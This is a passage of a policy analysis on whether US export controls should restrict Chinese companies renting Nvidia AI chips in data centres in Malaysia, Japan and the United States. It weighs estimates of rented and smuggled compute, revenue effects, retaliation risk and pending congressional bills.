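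The Malaysian government would also want something in return. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposed easier access to computing power for cooperative partners and tighter limits for countries where diversion is more likely (FDD 2025). Its criteria include cybersecurity, investment screening and research security. Malaysia would benefit under these criteria from stopping smuggling, but a country could do well on most of them and still let providers rent computing power openly to Chinese companies. An agreement meant to limit such rentals would need explicit terms covering them.

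Allied controls would matter most in places like Osaka, where Tencent reportedly uses many of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. BIS already claims authority over those chips. A Japanese rule would let Japanese officials inspect the site and punish the provider, but Japan would give up business such as the Tencent deal, which Tan values at $1.2 billion, or about $80,000 a chip.

Allies have followed the United States on export controls before. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, and in 2024 BIS created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain quantum and chipmaking items. But those governments were restricting products that their own companies made, whereas here they would be restricting a service based mainly on American chips, at some cost to local providers. The case for asking them may still grow stronger. Rogelberg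 (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that Konstantin Pilz, founder of the research initiative Center for Technology and Statecraft, expects smuggling networks to shift towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe as the South-East Asian route becomes harder.

### How far rental undermines the chip controls

Supporters of restriction argue that it makes no sense to withhold a chip while selling the computing power it provides. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI, not semiconductors. A Chinese company can train the same model on chips in Johor as in Shanghai. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, so the concern extends beyond shopping and video companies.

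Rogelberg reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But Huang called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He may be right about the past policy, since BIS knew about rentals and left most of them alone. That is a weaker argument for continuing to leave them alone if remote use and possession have the same effect.

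Estimates of the scale, as opposed to counts, suggest that rental matters a great deal. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent. The implied starting point is:

670,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.12 million H100 equivalents

Rented chips would then make up about three-eighths of the new total. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures, as Rogelberg reports them, imply a higher total. They put 13 per cent of Chinese remote access in the United States, most of it ByteDance's use of the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. If the share and the chip count refer to the same date, the worldwide total is at least 460,000 Blackwells, or well over a million H100 equivalents. The range for ByteDance alone is 10,000 to 200,000, so both totals are rough, order-of-magnitude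 estimates.

The Substrate's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that licences for Nvidia's H200 allow each Chinese customer up to 75,000 chips, while rentals had no cap and included better chips. A company that had used up its H200 allowance could rent Blackwells. This is strong evidence that rental undercut the limits on sales.

The same cap also makes near-total denial harder to defend. 75,000 H200s have about 100 times the aggregate TPP at which a rental needs a licence, since an H200 has practically the same TPP as an H100. If BIS is willing to let a company own that much computing power in China, where nobody can take it back, it needs a specific reason to refuse a much smaller rental in Malaysia, such as the chip's quality, the customer or the intended work.

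Smuggling is the other difficulty. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, equivalent to over a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. If the figure is even roughly right, China started with more chips than IAPS assumed, so the 60 per cent estimate is probably too high. The smuggling trade would also already be large, and a strict ban on rental could send some customers to it.

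### Whether anyone can watch and cut off rented chips

Opponents of a ban say that rented chips stay under the control of someone other than the customer. Access can indeed be cut off, as the removal of Megaspeed's businesses from two operators' sites showed. But the customer keeps whatever it has already made. If a provider ends a contract after a two-month training run, the customer can still run the finished model on other chips for years.

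The intelligence argument is weaker for most existing rentals. Tan says the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. The government does not have the same access to an independent Malaysian provider's data. Rogelberg reports an estimate that about 87 per cent of Chinese companies' remote access is outside the United States, which fits Tan's view that they prefer places where Washington can collect less intelligence.

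Nobody outside the government can judge how much the agencies learn from the rest. Tan reasonably suggests that Congress ask them before voting. If they learn very little, managed access would need better evidence from providers to justify it, such as the customer and usage checks that BIS already expects. Tan proposes applying strict checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing customers above a computing threshold, and concentrating licence reviews on clusters large enough to train leading models.

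### Revenue, dependence and Chinese chips

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. If those contracts ran for the five to seven years that Tan describes as typical in South-East Asia, they would be worth about $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion a year. Some of this business will return if BIS grants licences, and a provider may find another customer for the same chips. American companies also receive only part of the money, since Nvidia earns its share when it sells the chips and the rent goes largely to providers, landlords and lenders in the host countries.

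Nvidia claims more broadly that access to American computing keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. This is partly true, because engineers write code for the chips they use and switching takes time. But a developer that depends on Nvidia can still compete successfully with American AI companies. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Selling the hardware may therefore help Nvidia but hurt American model developers, who would prefer their Chinese competitors to have less of it.

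China's government is trying to reduce dependence on foreign chips in any case. According to Tan, it has required technology companies to use more Chinese chips, has shown little enthusiasm for the offer of H200s and is considering its own import restrictions. Renting abroad lets Chinese companies use Nvidia chips without importing them. This makes the government's domestic policy easier to sustain, and it weakens Washington's bargaining position, because a refusal to sell chips matters less to a company that can rent them.

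Beijing opposes tighter US controls and can retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed Chinese companies. China restricted rare-earth exports in response to both this and tariffs, and the two governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the US defence industry depends. The risk of retaliation is probably a better argument against cutting off China's access suddenly and completely than the prospect of keeping it dependent on Nvidia in the long term.

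For now, few Chinese chips are available to replace American ones abroad. Rogelberg describes Chinese AI chips as considerably weaker, and Tan reports a severe shortage of them for export. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate US rules, because it believed Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of the export controls. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

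The supply of buildings is much less of a constraint. DayOne's sites and others with Chinese owners or customers already have power, cooling and fast connections, and most of the publicly documented AI clusters in them use Nvidia hardware. If Huawei and its competitors begin exporting large numbers of chips, these sites will be ready to house them. Tan warns that strict checks could then push operators towards Chinese chips. This matters because the region's colocation market is expected to grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. The danger looks limited while Chinese chips are scarce, but larger if American policy stays unpredictable after the shortage ends.

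SemiAnalysis does not expect the November rule to end Chinese demand abroad. It forecasts that large Chinese cloud companies will double their overseas data-centre leasing between 2026 and 2029, Rogelberg reports. It also thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models overseas. That would partly meet BIS's aim, because training would become harder, but it would leave much of the region's business in place.

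The companies' positions largely follow their interests. Nvidia can sell to a data centre whether its users are Chinese or American, so it gains from anything that widens the market. Huang conceded at the hearing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Asked about its Chinese customers, Amazon Web Services said it follows all applicable US laws (Hale, *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI*). Tan reports that industry groups oppose a sweeping new power over cloud services. The large American providers have less reason to complain about the November rule, which burdens their foreign competitors and apparently leaves data centres in the United States alone.

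### Rentals inside the United States

If 12 million TPP of remote computing power is dangerous in Malaysia, it should be just as dangerous in Virginia, because a Chinese company can train the same model in either place. The 60,000 Blackwells that ByteDance may be renting from American providers have an aggregate TPP of about 2.4 billion, some 200 times the 12 million threshold. Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, is more than 30 times the threshold.

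Some of this computing power may not go to Chinese AI development. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business, and Rogelberg notes that some of the rentals may not serve Chinese laboratories. But BIS requires a licence for a comparable cluster in Johor without first proving that the customer is training an advanced model. It exempts only recommender systems.

Supporters of managed access can defend the difference. In the United States, courts have authority over the provider, intelligence agencies have clearer powers, and the government can order a service to stop. A policy that pushed Chinese customers from Johor to Virginia could therefore make their work easier to monitor. BIS has not given this as its reason, and the more likely explanation is that its export powers do not cover domestic sales.

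Those who favour denial see the gap as a mistake. Tan argues for closing both routes together, since restricting only foreign data centres encourages Chinese companies to rent in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS do so, but the House and Senate versions may each leave some users uncovered. The 2018 statute's definition of "foreign person" generally excludes companies incorporated in the United States, so the House text might not cover a Chinese group's Californian subsidiary, although it would cover engineers logging in from Beijing. The Senate text covers companies with a Chinese parent, but only when they connect from outside the United States, so a subsidiary whose engineers worked in California could fall outside both texts.

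Congress could also begin with reporting. The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider would have little commercial reason to report a customer as large as ByteDance. If Congress instead required American providers to report every restricted customer above 12 million TPP, the government would at least know whether ByteDance was renting 10,000 chips or 200,000 before deciding whether to stop it.
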